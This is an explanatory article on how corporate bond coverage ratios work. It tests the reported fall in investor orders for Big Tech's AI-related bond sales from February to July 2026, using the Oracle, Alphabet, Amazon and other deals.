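# The fall in investor orders for Big Tech's AI bonds, February to July 2026

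## How is a corporate bond sold, and what does its coverage ratio measure?

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres, for their own services and for customers who rent computing power. The term usually covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Building for artificial intelligence has made them some of the largest investors in the American economy. By March 2026 the five had forecast capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, according to a Bloomberg report in Treasury & Risk. Amazon alone planned to spend about $200 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment. Bloomberg estimated that 21 other companies, including Exxon Mobil, Walmart and the largest US-based carmakers, would spend a combined $180 billion.

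Sums of that size strain even very profitable companies, and in 2025 the hyperscalers began to borrow heavily to help meet them. Much of the money came from corporate bonds, which are tradable loans. Investors lend the company cash, and it pays them interest and repays the principal on a fixed date. Hyperscalers and related businesses raised $44 billion from the US investment-grade market in 2024 and $170 billion in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited in City AM's *Big Tech's AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*, and the bank expected about $400 billion in 2026. Investment-grade bonds are rated BBB- or Baa3 or higher, which signals a low risk of default. Banks and telecoms groups had long been the main borrowers in that market.

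A bond's coverage ratio is the amount investors order for each dollar on sale, and it is a common measure of demand for a new bond. For hyperscaler bonds, the ratio fell from nearly 5 in February 2026 to below 2 in July, according to the asset manager Apollo (2026). Banks collect these orders during the sale, which usually takes less than a day.

### The day of a sale

Frequent borrowers keep their legal documents on file with the regulator so they can sell bonds at short notice. The company hires a group of banks, called underwriters or bookrunners, to find buyers. First-time borrowers may spend a week or two presenting themselves to investors. For frequent borrowers, the banks can collect all the orders within a few hours, and they rarely keep taking orders overnight because the market might move, according to *Conflicts of interest and associated conduct risks during the debt capital raising*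 (2020) by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators.

In the morning the banks announce the borrower's name, the maturities on offer and sometimes a target size. Large sales are split into parts called tranches, each with its own maturity and interest rate. Amazon's dollar sale in March 2026 had 11, with maturities from 2 to 50 years. For each tranche the banks also give initial price talk, a first suggestion of the spread, which is the extra yield over a US government bond of similar maturity. They quote the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the ten-year Treasury yields 4.5% and the price talk is 120 basis points, the ten-year tranche would yield about 5.7%.

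Banks deliberately set the initial spread higher than they expect the final spread to be. Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds*, examined 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds that companies sold between October 2019 and December 2023, and found an average initial spread of 159 basis points and an average final spread of 134. A high initial spread attracts orders quickly and lowers the risk of ending the day with unsold bonds. A spread that starts too low is also hard to raise, because investors expect it only to fall during the sale. The *Primary Market Handbook* (2018) of ICMA, a European-focused trade body, assumes this convention.

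Fund managers, insurers and other institutions then send in their orders, and the banks record them in a shared order book. Each order gives an amount and sometimes the lowest spread the investor will accept. The total usually peaks while the initial price talk still stands, and this highest total is called the peak book. The banks then cut the spread, often in more than one step. *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets* (Siani, 2022) describes four rounds of proposed spreads and orders in a US sale. As the yield falls, some investors reduce or withdraw their orders. The orders that remain at the final spread make up the final book.

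*Orderbook demand for corporate bonds* (Krebbers, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) gives a timetable for a typical euro sale, and the sequence in the United States is much the same. The banks announce the deal at 8:15, revise the guidance at 10:40, publish the final terms at 11:20 and close the order book at 11:30. Until then, an investor can change or cancel an order. Afterwards the order is firm, and anyone who backs out breaches a contract and risks exclusion from later sales. Investors learn at 13:45 how many bonds they will get, and trading can begin an hour later.

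The borrower must also decide how much to sell. When orders are plentiful, it may "upsize" the deal, or sell more than it first announced. Siani estimated that, within the day, companies reduce the amount they sell by about 2% on average for each 10 basis points of extra spread, so they tend to sell more when borrowing costs less.

When orders exceed the bonds on offer, the banks have to ration the bonds, and they follow no single formula. The considerations IOSCO lists include the size of the order, the investor's past dealings with the bank, the investor's long-term commitment to the borrower, and the borrower's wishes about who should hold the debt. Many borrowers would like to avoid "flippers", who buy in order to sell within days, but in Siani's data for 2010 to 2020, investors resold about 20% of the average bond in its first week.

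Those resales take place in the secondary market, where investors trade with one another and with dealers. If the yield drops as soon as trading starts, the borrower has probably paid more than it needed to. Before the sale, bankers also compare the new bond's yield with the yield on the same company's older bonds. The difference is the new-issue concession, which gives investors a reason to buy the new bond instead of an older one.

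### One deal, several ratios

The coverage ratio is a simple division:

coverage ratio = investors' orders ÷ amount of bonds sold

Traders also call the coverage ratio the cover ratio or the bid-to-cover ratio. When orders come to three times the amount sold, they also say the deal was "three times oversubscribed". The interest coverage ratio is a different measure, which compares a company's profits with its interest bill.

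The coverage ratio is hard to interpret because orders and the size of the sale both change during the day. Suppose a company announces a $10 billion sale at an initial spread of 120 basis points, and orders climb to $40 billion. The banks cut the spread to 95 basis points, and investors withdraw $10 billion of orders. Pleased with the price, the company increases the sale to $12 billion.

| Orders counted | Divided by the $10 billion first announced | Divided by the $12 billion sold |
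|---|---|---|
| Peak book, $40 billion | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Final book, $30 billion | 3.0 | 2.5 |

A reporter writing at noon would put the coverage at 4 times, while a database that uses the final terms would show 2.5 for the same investors on the same day. Part of the gap arises because the company borrowed an extra $2 billion when demand was good. A comparison between two deals therefore needs to use the same kind of order book for both, and the final size of each deal.

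Hotchkiss and colleagues call the loss of orders between the two books attrition. As a share of the peak it is:

share of orders lost = (peak book − final book) ÷ peak book

In the invented deal, orders fell from their peak by (40 − 30) ÷ 40, or 25%. The average fall in their sample was 18.6%. The average peak book was 4.4 times the size of the bond, so the typical final book must have been around 3.6 times. Krebbers and colleagues, who used only final books, found a mean of 3.8 and a median of 3.2 for 1,846 euro tranches from 2001 to 2020, with a range from 0.67 to 22. Bloomberg's average for US investment-grade deals in early 2026 was about 4.1, according to Treasury & Risk. A ratio of 2 is therefore low by recent standards, though it still means investors asked for twice as many bonds as the company sold.

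### The yield on offer

Orders depend on price, which a coverage ratio leaves out. Hotchkiss and colleagues measured this connection by dividing each bond's attrition by the cut in its spread. The average bond lost about 0.8% of its peak orders for every basis point the banks cut. Larger bonds lost less, but if their orders respond weakly to yield, the banks must also add more yield to bring in each additional buyer. Hotchkiss and colleagues suggest that the response is weaker because large deals need many investors at once, and investors are slow to move money.

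A bank could raise the coverage of almost any deal by offering more yield, and some very high ratios have come from borrowers in trouble. In April 2020 the American retailer Nordstrom, which had closed all its stores because of the pandemic, needed $600 million. It offered 8.75%, its highest bond yield since before the 2008 financial crisis, and received $6 billion of orders, ten times the amount on sale. Investors ordered so much because the bond was cheap. Siani, who describes the deal, notes that the spread fell by more than 100 basis points on the first day of trading. In two decades of euro data, average coverage was also highest in the middle of the financial crisis, at 5.5 times in 2009, compared with 2.8 times in the calmer market of 2018.

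Banks also have some choice about how large an order book to build. When small changes in yield bring in many buyers, banks can open at a lower spread and accept fewer surplus orders, and Hotchkiss and colleagues found that they do. When investors are nervous, banks want more surplus orders in case a large order is withdrawn or the first buyers sell immediately. Siani offers another explanation for part of the surplus. She found that banks gathered smaller books when selling their own bonds than when selling comparable bonds for clients, and she reads this as a sign that they let clients pay too much, which benefits investors. Her evidence is only suggestive, but under either explanation the size of the book reflects the seller's tactics as well as investor demand.

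Coverage also varies with how often a company borrows. In the euro sample, the least frequent borrowers drew orders of 4.3 times the amount sold, and the most frequent drew 3.3 times. Krebbers and colleagues attribute this to diversification, since an investor who already holds plenty of a company's debt gains little by adding more. An occasional borrower that becomes a regular one might therefore expect lower coverage even if its finances stay the same.

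### Where the numbers come from

European banks routinely disclose the final order book shortly after pricing. In the United States, bankers usually pass order figures on by word of mouth. According to Krebbers and colleagues, bankers avoid publishing the figures because they would then have to register them with the regulator and include them in the offering documents. Reporters rely on unnamed people who know the deal. The order total for Amazon's March sale came from such sources, and four of the managing banks declined to comment on it.

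Such figures may be accurate. The same banks answer daily surveys from commercial data firms, whose records Siani used. But an unnamed banker can choose whether to cite the peak or the final order book, and the peak sounds more impressive.

### Inflated orders

Investors expect to receive less of a bond than they order, so they have a reason to order more than they want. Suppose ten funds each want $100 million of a $500 million bond. If each orders that amount, orders total $1 billion, coverage is 2 times, and an equal split gives each fund $50 million. If each fund foresees this and orders $200 million instead, orders total $2 billion and coverage rises to 4 times, but the funds want no more of the bond than before and each still gets $50 million.

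A rapid cut in the spread can lead to more padding, because investors infer that the book is large, expect a smaller share, and raise their orders again. But once funds come to expect fuller allocations, perhaps because companies are selling so many bonds, they no longer need to pad their orders, and the ratio in the example drops from 4 back to 2 with no loss of real demand. The risk of receiving too many bonds also limits padding. If seven of the ten funds pulled out at the last minute, the other three would receive about $167 million each, well above what they wanted, and would probably sell the excess at a loss.

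Something like this seems to have happened in several well-known deals. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sold $12 billion of bonds after orders peaked at about $100 billion. The bonds then fell below their issue price, and the trade press blamed padded orders (GlobalCapital, *Order inflation takes blame for Aramco bond slide*). Uzbekistan's first international bond drew $8.5 billion of orders for $1 billion of debt and lost 0.7 points the day after pricing, according to GlobalCapital's *I like big books and I cannot lie*. A fall in price proves little about any single order, but it suggests that few investors still wanted more of the bonds, since they could have bought them in the market.

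The most detailed test of whether investors pad their orders covers bonds sold by the euro area's two rescue funds, the EFSF and the ESM, rather than by companies. For *Investor demand in syndicated bond issuances*, Hillebrand, Mravlak and Schwendner (2022) obtained 11,935 individual orders from 97 of the funds' sales between 2014 and 2020. They reasoned that if investors were padding, the biggest books would contain unusually large orders, whereas broad interest would produce a greater number of orders. The size of the book had a correlation of 87% with the number of orders and 61% with average order size. They concluded that there was no significant inflation and that such books are a good measure of demand.

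That conclusion seems a little strong. Orders did get larger as order books grew, and the test does not show whether the increase was padding or real demand. The rescue funds are also official borrowers, and orders for their bonds came to only about 2.1 times the amount sold over the whole period, so investors had less rationing to anticipate than in a deal covered five times. Siani takes a similarly benign view of orders for American companies' bonds, because investors deal with the same banks repeatedly and would suffer for misleading them, but she does not test this argument.

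Regulators are divided over inflated orders. Some IOSCO members surveyed for the 2020 report replied that they were not common. But Hong Kong's regulator introduced a code of conduct in August 2022 after complaints that included claims that banks themselves padded books with anonymous or in-house orders, according to IFR's *SFC bond code still hard to crack*. In Europe, inflating orders is illegal but almost impossible to prove, according to GlobalCapital's *Blame the ECB for Spain's lost orders*, because a bank can expose an insincere order only by filling it and risking that the investor dumps the bonds. Under one ICMA standard (2023), meant mainly for Asia, banks leave out of their updates any order they know or reasonably suspect to be inflated. ICMA's *Primary Market Handbook* (2022) acknowledges that a final book may still contain some padding even after banks remove such orders.

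A more practical remedy is for borrowers to fix the size and the spread at the outset, as GlobalCapital's *Waiting for the drop* proposes. This would remove the uncertainty that makes order books swell and shrink, because investors who would leave at a lower yield would never place an order. The borrower would report a smaller peak book but might sell its bonds just as well.

### How a Treasury auction differs

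The US government sells its bonds by auction, and its official information on each auction includes a bid-to-cover ratio, which looks like a corporate bond's coverage ratio. Before each sale, the Treasury issues a public notice with the amount on offer and the terms (U.S. Treasury, 2010). The bid-to-cover ratio is the total amount bid divided by the total amount awarded, and the Treasury's rules exclude what the Federal Reserve bids for and receives on its own account. The rules are public, and TreasuryDirect's *Auction Rules & Process FAQs* links to them.

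In a Treasury auction, a bid is an offer to buy a stated amount, and it binds the bidder once the auction closes. The auction has no morning of price talk during which bidders can place a large order and later withdraw it. The Treasury also doesn't increase the size of the sale at midday in response to strong bids, so the denominator of the coverage ratio stays close to the announced amount.

The Treasury's bid-to-cover ratio counts every bid, including those at yields too high to win any bonds, while the final book of a corporate sale contains only investors who accept the final spread. A bid-to-cover ratio of 2.5 at a Treasury auction therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a coverage ratio of 2.5 on a company's bond. Comparisons between Treasury auctions are also far more reliable than comparisons between corporate sales.

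## Where does the fall from 5 times to under 2 times come from, and does it compare like with like?

Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo, published the figure on 15 July 2026 in a note consisting of a chart, a few lines of text and a footnote. Slok took the drop from nearly 5 to below 2 as a sign that investors may need wider spreads to buy more of these bonds. Two days later, Ma (2026) reported the figure in Fortune, in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, alongside a fall in the stock market. Ma added that the ratio for investment-grade bonds as a whole had fallen by only about half a point over the same months.

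### Slok's definition

Slok's footnote uses the usual formula, reported orders divided by the amount issued, but applies it to each tranche separately. It cites Bloomberg as the data source.

Slok does not say which companies or currencies the chart covers. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, each sold $25 billion of bonds in June, and some counts of hyperscaler debt include them. IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) put orders for Amazon's dollar and euro bonds in March at the equivalent of $158 billion, or 2.9 times the $53.8 billion sold. Orders for the dollar bonds alone were between 3.2 and 3.4 times the amount sold. Alphabet raised $31.51 billion in dollars, sterling and Swiss francs in February, according to The Financial Express' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (2026).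 Only $20 billion of that was in dollars, so a dollar-only chart would leave out more than a third of it.

A ratio calculated by tranche also depends on how the tranches are averaged. Suppose a company sells $9 billion of ten-year bonds, with $18 billion of orders, and $1 billion of two-year bonds, with $6 billion of orders. Total orders of $24 billion for $10 billion of bonds give a ratio of 2.4, but the simple average of the two tranches' ratios, 2 and 6, is 4. The choice of method could matter here because Oracle's February sale had eight tranches and Alphabet's had seven, and demand can vary a lot between maturities. SpaceX's shortest bonds, for instance, were its most popular.

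The largest gap in the definition concerns the order book: Slok does not say whether the "reported" orders are peak or final totals.

Apollo also has a commercial interest in the subject. It provides large companies with private financing as an alternative to public bonds, and describes itself on its website as "a key financing partner" for innovative industries. A technology company that expects weak demand for its bonds is a potential Apollo customer. This is a reason to check the figure against other sources, and enough order totals are public to do so.

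### Seven sales

The table covers seven large dollar sales, worth $182 billion in all. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Sale in 2026 | Amount sold | Peak book | Final book | Peak ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 2 February | 25 | 129 | 109 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Alphabet, 9 February | 20 | over 100 | – | over 5.0 | – |
| Amazon, 10 March | 37 | 126 | 119 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Meta, April | 25 | 96 | – | 3.8 | – |
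| Nvidia, June | 25 | 85 | – | 3.4 | – |
| SpaceX, 23 June | 25 | 89 | 73 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Amazon, 7 July | 25 | 62 | 41 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The $129 billion peak in orders for Oracle's bonds comes from TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026). The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026) gave a peak of $126 billion, and IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle's market access* (2026) gave "more than" $125 billion. All three figures put the peak ratio between 5.0 and 5.2.

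The final order book for Oracle comes from a chart by the Japanese bank MUFG (2026), which ranks the largest final books for dollar investment-grade bonds up to 11 March. The chart lists Oracle at $109 billion but doesn't date the sale. Oracle had also sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, but orders for those peaked at nearly $88 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025), or at $90 billion, according to TwentyFour. A final book cannot be larger than the peak, so the $109 billion must belong to the February sale.

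The Edge Singapore (2026) reported that orders for Alphabet's bonds peaked at more than $100 billion. Alphabet is missing from MUFG's ranking, whose smallest entry is $101 billion, so its final orders were at most $101 billion and probably well below that. Oracle lost 15.5% of its peak orders before pricing. If Alphabet lost the same share of $100 billion, it ended with about $85 billion, or 4.2 times the amount sold.

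Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* gives Amazon's March figure as about $126 billion but does not call it a peak. MUFG's final figure is $119 billion, so the $126 billion must come from earlier in the day and was probably at or near the peak. Both July figures come from SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026).

The ratio of orders to bonds sold depends on when it is reported, as SpaceX's sale shows. Before the bonds priced, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* that orders would be more than four times the sale if SpaceX sold only $20 billion, the low end of its target. SpaceX sold $25 billion, so the peak orders of $89 billion were 3.6 times the sale. Orders had also fallen to $73 billion by then, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 Billion Bond Sale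 Meets Skepticism from Debt Investors* (2026), which made the final ratio 2.9.

Mealha (2026) reported in *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* that Nvidia's orders were roughly $85 billion. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Eyes $20B Debt Sale as AI Cash Flow Soars* (2026) identifies that figure as the peak. Meta's $96 billion is also a peak.

### Peak orders and final orders

Oracle in February and Amazon in July make a convenient pair, because each sold $25 billion and both order books are known for each.

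| Basis | Oracle, February | Amazon, July | Fall in points | Fall in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak to peak | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 52% |
| Final to final | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 62% |
| February peak to July final | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 68% |

Coverage fell by more than half whether measured by peak or final orders, so differences in reporting don't explain the decline. But comparing February's peak order book with July's final one overstates the fall by 0.8 points, or about 30%, relative to a like-for-like comparison.

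Slok may have compared peak orders in February with final orders in July. If the July figure reflects only Amazon's sale, "below 2" must mean final orders, because the peak ratio was 2.5. February's "nearly 5" looks more like peak orders. Oracle and Alphabet together had peak orders of at least $229 billion for $45 billion of bonds, or 5.1 times. If Alphabet lost orders at Oracle's rate, their final ratio would be about 4.3. It could have been at most 4.7, if Alphabet's final orders just missed MUFG's ranking.

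This evidence is circumstantial. Taking a simple average across tranches, or including Alphabet's sterling and Swiss franc bonds, could push either month's figure up or down. Still, the evidence is enough to treat "from 5 to below 2" as a rough description. The public totals better support "from about 5 to 2.5" or "from about 4.4 to 1.6".

### Two accounts of Amazon's fall

Amazon is the only company that appears twice in the table, and published comparisons of its two sales give quite different figures. The Swiss bank UBS put the fall at from 3.4 times to 1.6 times, according to 董's Chinese-language report, *AI发债潮仍在继续，但市场正变得“更加挑剔”*. Fortune reported a fall from 3.2 times to 2.5 times, first in Gerut's (2026) *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield*, which drew on Bank of America research, and again in Ma's article.

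The order totals explain the disagreement. Amazon's March sale had a peak ratio of 126 ÷ 37, or 3.4, and a final ratio of 119 ÷ 37, or 3.2. In July the peak was 62 ÷ 25, or 2.5, and the final ratio was 41 ÷ 25, or 1.6. UBS's pair matches the March peak and July final ratios, while Fortune's matches the March final and July peak ratios. Neither article states whether it used peak or final orders, but all four numbers fit to the first decimal place.

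| | July peak (2.5) | July final (1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **March peak (3.4)** | 27% fall | 52% fall (UBS) |
| **March final (3.2)** | 23% fall (Fortune) | 49% fall |

UBS's comparison exaggerates the decline, but only slightly if measured by final orders. Fortune's comparison understates it, and by a lot on the same measure. Fortune's numbers imply that Amazon's coverage fell by less than a quarter, while the final book shows a fall of about half.

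The consistent comparisons, 27% and 49%, are also far apart because investors behaved differently once the banks began to cut the spread. Amazon's order book shrank by about 6% between the two totals in March and by 34% in July. The cut was no larger in July, when the banks took 20 basis points off the spread on the longest bonds, compared with 25 in March.

Amazon lost about 0.2% of its peak orders for each basis point it cut from the spread in March, and 1.7% in July. Oracle, which cut its spreads by around 30 basis points, lost 0.5% per basis point, and SpaceX lost 0.7%. Hotchkiss and colleagues found an average of about 0.8%. These estimates are crude because the Amazon and SpaceX figures compare the cut on one tranche with the orders for all tranches. Still, the change at Amazon between March and July is too large to be explained by rounding. Many of the investors in the July peak book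 wanted the bonds only at the opening price, or had never wanted as many as they ordered.

For that reason the final ratio is the better guide to how the July sale went.

### Different borrowers and different sizes

In the table, February's sales are by Oracle and Alphabet and July's is by Amazon, so comparing the two months mixes a change in investors' appetite with a change of borrower. Oracle has a BBB rating, and its ten-year bonds paid 1.45 percentage points over Treasuries, about half a point more than the average for American companies with similar ratings, by TwentyFour's figures. Oracle had also promised to sell no more bonds in 2026. Amazon has a much higher rating and had become a regular borrower, selling more than $100 billion of bonds in the year to July.

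The fall is smaller when Amazon is compared only with itself. Measured by peak orders, the ratio fell 2.7 points, from 5.2 at Oracle's February sale to 2.5 at Amazon's July sale. Amazon's own ratio fell only 0.9 points between March and July, and the other 1.8 points are the difference between Oracle's February sale and Amazon's March sale. Measured by final orders, Amazon's own decline was 1.6 points and the difference between the first two sales was 1.1.

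The early part of the fall happened because Amazon sold $12 billion more in bonds than Oracle, not because investors ordered less. Peak orders were nearly the same, at $129 billion for Oracle and $126 billion for Amazon. Final orders rose from $109 billion to $119 billion, which MUFG ranked as the largest final order book of all time. Amazon had first planned to raise $25 billion to $30 billion and increased the sale after receiving large orders. If it had sold only $25 billion with the same peak orders, its ratio would have been 5.0, almost the same as Oracle's.

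Alphabet also increased its sale from the $15 billion initially expected to $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). At the original size, peak orders would have been at least 6.7 times the sale. Because companies tend to enlarge their most popular sales, the ratio of orders to sale size understates demand for those sales.

July was different because the orders themselves fell sharply. Amazon's peak orders were half as large as in March, and its final orders were about a third as large. The sale was also about a third smaller, so Amazon's ratio of orders to bonds sold fell less than the dollar value of its orders. However, investors may place smaller orders when they know that fewer bonds are on offer.

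Five of the bond sales in the table, by Oracle, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon (in July), were exactly $25 billion each, so the differences between their ratios come entirely from orders.

### Few sales, uneven steps

With so few deals, one sale can decide a month's figure. The table has two sales in February, one each in March and April, none in May, and two in June only if Nvidia and SpaceX count. July has one, and Slok published the note halfway through that month. The peak ratios were a little above 5 in February, between 3.4 and 3.8 from March to June, and 2.5 in July, so they fell in two steps, though a line drawn through them looks like a steady decline. Without July, the series would show high demand in February followed by four months of fairly stable demand.

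The "below 2" figure thus appears to depend on Amazon's sale alone. One poor sale may reflect the borrower or the week of the sale. Amazon was selling to investors who had bought $50 billion of bonds from Nvidia and SpaceX in the previous month, and the SpaceX bonds had already lost value in the secondary market.

The choice of starting month has a smaller effect. Peak orders for Oracle's September 2025 sale were about 4.9 times the amount sold, so its ratio of 5.2 in February 2026 was not unusual for the company. Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025 had peak orders of $125 billion and final orders of $116 billion, or 4.2 and 3.9 times the amount sold. If the decline were measured from Meta's sale, the ratio would fall by 1.7 by July using peak orders, or by 2.2 using final orders.

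### Compared with the rest of the market

A weaker bond market would have reduced coverage for every borrower, so the hyperscalers' decline should be compared with the market's. Bloomberg's average for American investment-grade sales in 2026 was 4.1 times in March and about 4 times in June and July, but it covers the year to date and so responds slowly to a bad month. Slok's chart compares the two months directly. Ma read a half-point fall from it, which is roughly an eighth of the market's usual ratio. Amazon's ratio fell by 27% or 49% between March and July, depending on which order book is used. The general market can explain some of that, particularly when the ratio is based on peak orders, but most of the decline was specific to Amazon or to bonds like Amazon's.

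It is unclear whether Bloomberg's average uses peak or final order books, and its reporters have compared it with both. The June article carried by Treasury & Risk compared SpaceX's final ratio of 2.9 with the average of about 4. In July, Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026) compared Amazon's peak ratio of 2.5 with the same average. If the average uses final books, the comparable figure for Amazon is 1.6, and its shortfall was much larger than the article implied. If it uses peak books, the comparable figure for SpaceX is 3.6, which is not far from normal. The level of the average doesn't show which it uses, because Bloomberg's 4.1 lies between the typical peak and final ratios in Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample.

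The average is also harder to reach in sales this large. A company selling $1 billion of bonds needs $4 billion of orders, which a few dozen fund managers could supply. For a $25 billion sale, the company needs $100 billion. By MUFG's count, a final book of that size would have ranked about tenth in the dollar market's history as of March 2026. Amazon's March sale had the largest final book on record, but its orders were 3.2 times the amount sold, still below the average.

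## Why did investors order five times what Oracle and Alphabet sold in February?

Orders had been strong since the previous autumn and peaked in February. Fund managers had plenty of new money, most hyperscalers had only recently begun to borrow heavily, and banks opened the sales at generous spreads. Oracle also told investors that it would probably sell new bonds only once in 2026.

### Meta's record order book

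On 30 October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in six tranches. The company increased the sale by $5 billion because orders were so large (Hoffman, *US IG Wrap — Meta $30bn bond boosts volumes*). Orders peaked at about $125 billion, beating the record of $120 billion that the pharmacy company CVS set in 2018 (Bloomberg, *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders*, 2025).

Orders were high partly because fund managers had cash to invest and relatively few additional bonds to buy. Investors had added money to short- and medium-term investment-grade funds for 25 weeks in a row, the longest run in four years, and most companies selling bonds that year were replacing old debt, according to Treasury & Risk (2025).

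Meta also attracted orders by offering extra yield. Its banks opened the ten-year tranche at 110 basis points over Treasuries and priced it at 78, with similar cuts on the other tranches. Credit Flow Research's *CFR CREDIT CLOSE* (2025) estimates that, even at the final spreads, the new bonds yielded 13 to 17 basis points more than Meta's existing ones. For HSBC, Santander and NatWest, which sold bonds on the same day, the difference was 4 to 7 basis points.

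Spreads on Meta's October 2025 bonds narrowed in the first days of trading, according to Tradeweb data in The DESK's *Origination*. But other technology companies soon followed with large bond sales, and by mid-November Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) described growing unease about the borrowing. When Meta returned in April 2026, its new 40-year bond paid 147 basis points over Treasuries, compared with 110 in October, according to The Technology Express' *Meta Raises $25B Bonds as AI Debt Demand Weakens*. An investor who had waited those six months could have earned 37 basis points more for almost the same risk.

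Gerut reported that Bank of America later called Amazon's July sale the weakest new issue by a hyperscaler since Meta's. That implies the bank rated Meta's sale at least as poorly, although GlobalCapital's *Bond Deals of the Year* had named it the best dollar corporate bond of 2025. Both judgements can be reasonable, because a sale that raises $30 billion in a day may serve the borrower better than the buyers.

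Oracle's September 2025 sale is a clearer warning against trusting a large order book. Investors ordered almost five times the $18 billion of bonds on offer, but by February their spreads had widened by 60 to 80 basis points, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. IFR put the buyers' paper losses at more than $1 billion, or at least 5.6% of what they bought.

### Oracle's single sale

Oracle had more debt than most of its rivals before the AI boom, because it had borrowed to buy other companies and its own shares. It was now borrowing again to build data centres, largely for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its shares had fallen 60% since September, and some buyers of the September bonds were suing, alleging that Oracle had misled them about how much more debt it would need. The Star wrote that the bonds were "trading like junk". Ten-year Oracle bonds paid about 175 basis points over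 Treasuries, compared with about 95 for an index of BBB-rated companies.

On Sunday 1 February, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it from shares and securities that convert into shares. The rest would come from a bond sale, the only one the company expected to make in 2026. Some investors had expected it to sell $40 billion to $60 billion of debt. Spreads on its existing bonds quickly narrowed by about 30 basis points.

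The banks opened the new sale on Monday. The table uses figures from Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars and spreads in basis points over Treasuries.

| Maturity | Amount sold | Opening spread | Final spread | Peak orders | Final orders | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, fixed rate | 3.0 | 125 | 95 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 1% |
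| 3 years, floating rate | 0.5 | – | – | 2.8 | 2.1 | 25% |
| 5 years | 3.5 | 145 | 115 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 9% |
| 7 years | 3.0 | 160 | 130 | 16.6 | 13.7 | 18% |
| 10 years | 5.0 | 175 | 145 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 9% |
| 20 years | 2.25 | 200 | 170 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 32% |
| 30 years | 5.0 | 210 | 180 | 24.2 | 20.5 | 15% |
| 40 years | 2.75 | 225 | 195 | 17.4 | 12.8 | 27% |

The ten-year tranche shows why a wide opening spread attracts orders. The banks opened at 175 basis points, roughly where Oracle's older ten-year bonds had traded before the announcement, but those bonds had since rallied to about 140. Anyone who received the new bond at the opening spread would have gained 35 basis points over the market, worth about 2.6% of the price. Investors knew that the banks would cut the spread, but they could withdraw their orders afterward.

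By the end of the day that bargain had disappeared. Informa Connect estimated that the new bonds yielded about 1 basis point less than comparable older ones, while IFR wrote that Oracle had offered concessions to attract buyers. The two accounts may differ because they used different comparisons. The older ten-year bond paid 5 basis points less than the new one, but Informa Connect added a few basis points to the older bond's spread because the new bond matures later.

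Either way, investors wanted 4.3 times as many bonds as Oracle sold. Meta's final orders in October were 3.9 times what it sold, even though it offered a much larger concession. Oracle's final spreads remained high for its rating, so investors could earn a good yield even without a discount to its older bonds.

Every fixed-rate tranche had the same cut of 30 basis points, but the three-year tranche kept almost all its orders while the 20-year tranche lost about a third. Orders for the 20-year and 40-year bonds peaked at more than six times the amount sold, but by the close, orders for all eight tranches were between 4.0 and 4.6 times. Some of the buyers who withdrew orders probably needed a higher yield, and others may have padded their orders.

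The tranche figures also provide a check on Slok's method for this sale. A simple average of the eight tranches' ratios is 5.3 at the peak and 4.3 at the close, almost the same as the ratios for the whole sale.

Oracle's statement about future borrowing raised orders too. Investors pay less for a company's bonds if they expect many more to follow, so halving the expected supply made each bond more attractive. The statement also concentrated demand in one sale, because a fund that had planned to buy $200 million of Oracle bonds over several sales now had to place the whole order on Monday.

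The new shares made the bonds safer because shareholders bear losses before bondholders do. Existing shareholders were less pleased, since new shares dilute their holdings, and Oracle's stock closed 2.7% lower that day. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*, attribute the fall to renewed worry about OpenAI after Oracle posted a message defending OpenAI's ability to pay.

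Oracle had only said what it expected, though several accounts described its statement as a promise. Oracle (2026) repeated the expectation in June, then sold more bonds on 2 November at interest rates from 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The banks opened the 20-year tranche at about 360 basis points over Treasuries, compared with 200 in February, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026). The price February's buyers paid had reflected a year without new supply, but Oracle sold more bonds after nine months.

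### Alphabet's sales in three currencies

Investors placed more than $100 billion of orders for the $20 billion of dollar bonds Alphabet sold on 9 February, according to The Star's *Alphabet taps global markets in AI arms race* (2026), even though Alphabet offered neither a high spread nor the prospect of scarcity. Its credit rating, Aa2/AA+, was much stronger than Oracle's. It had also just said that it might spend $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as the year before, so investors could expect it to borrow again.

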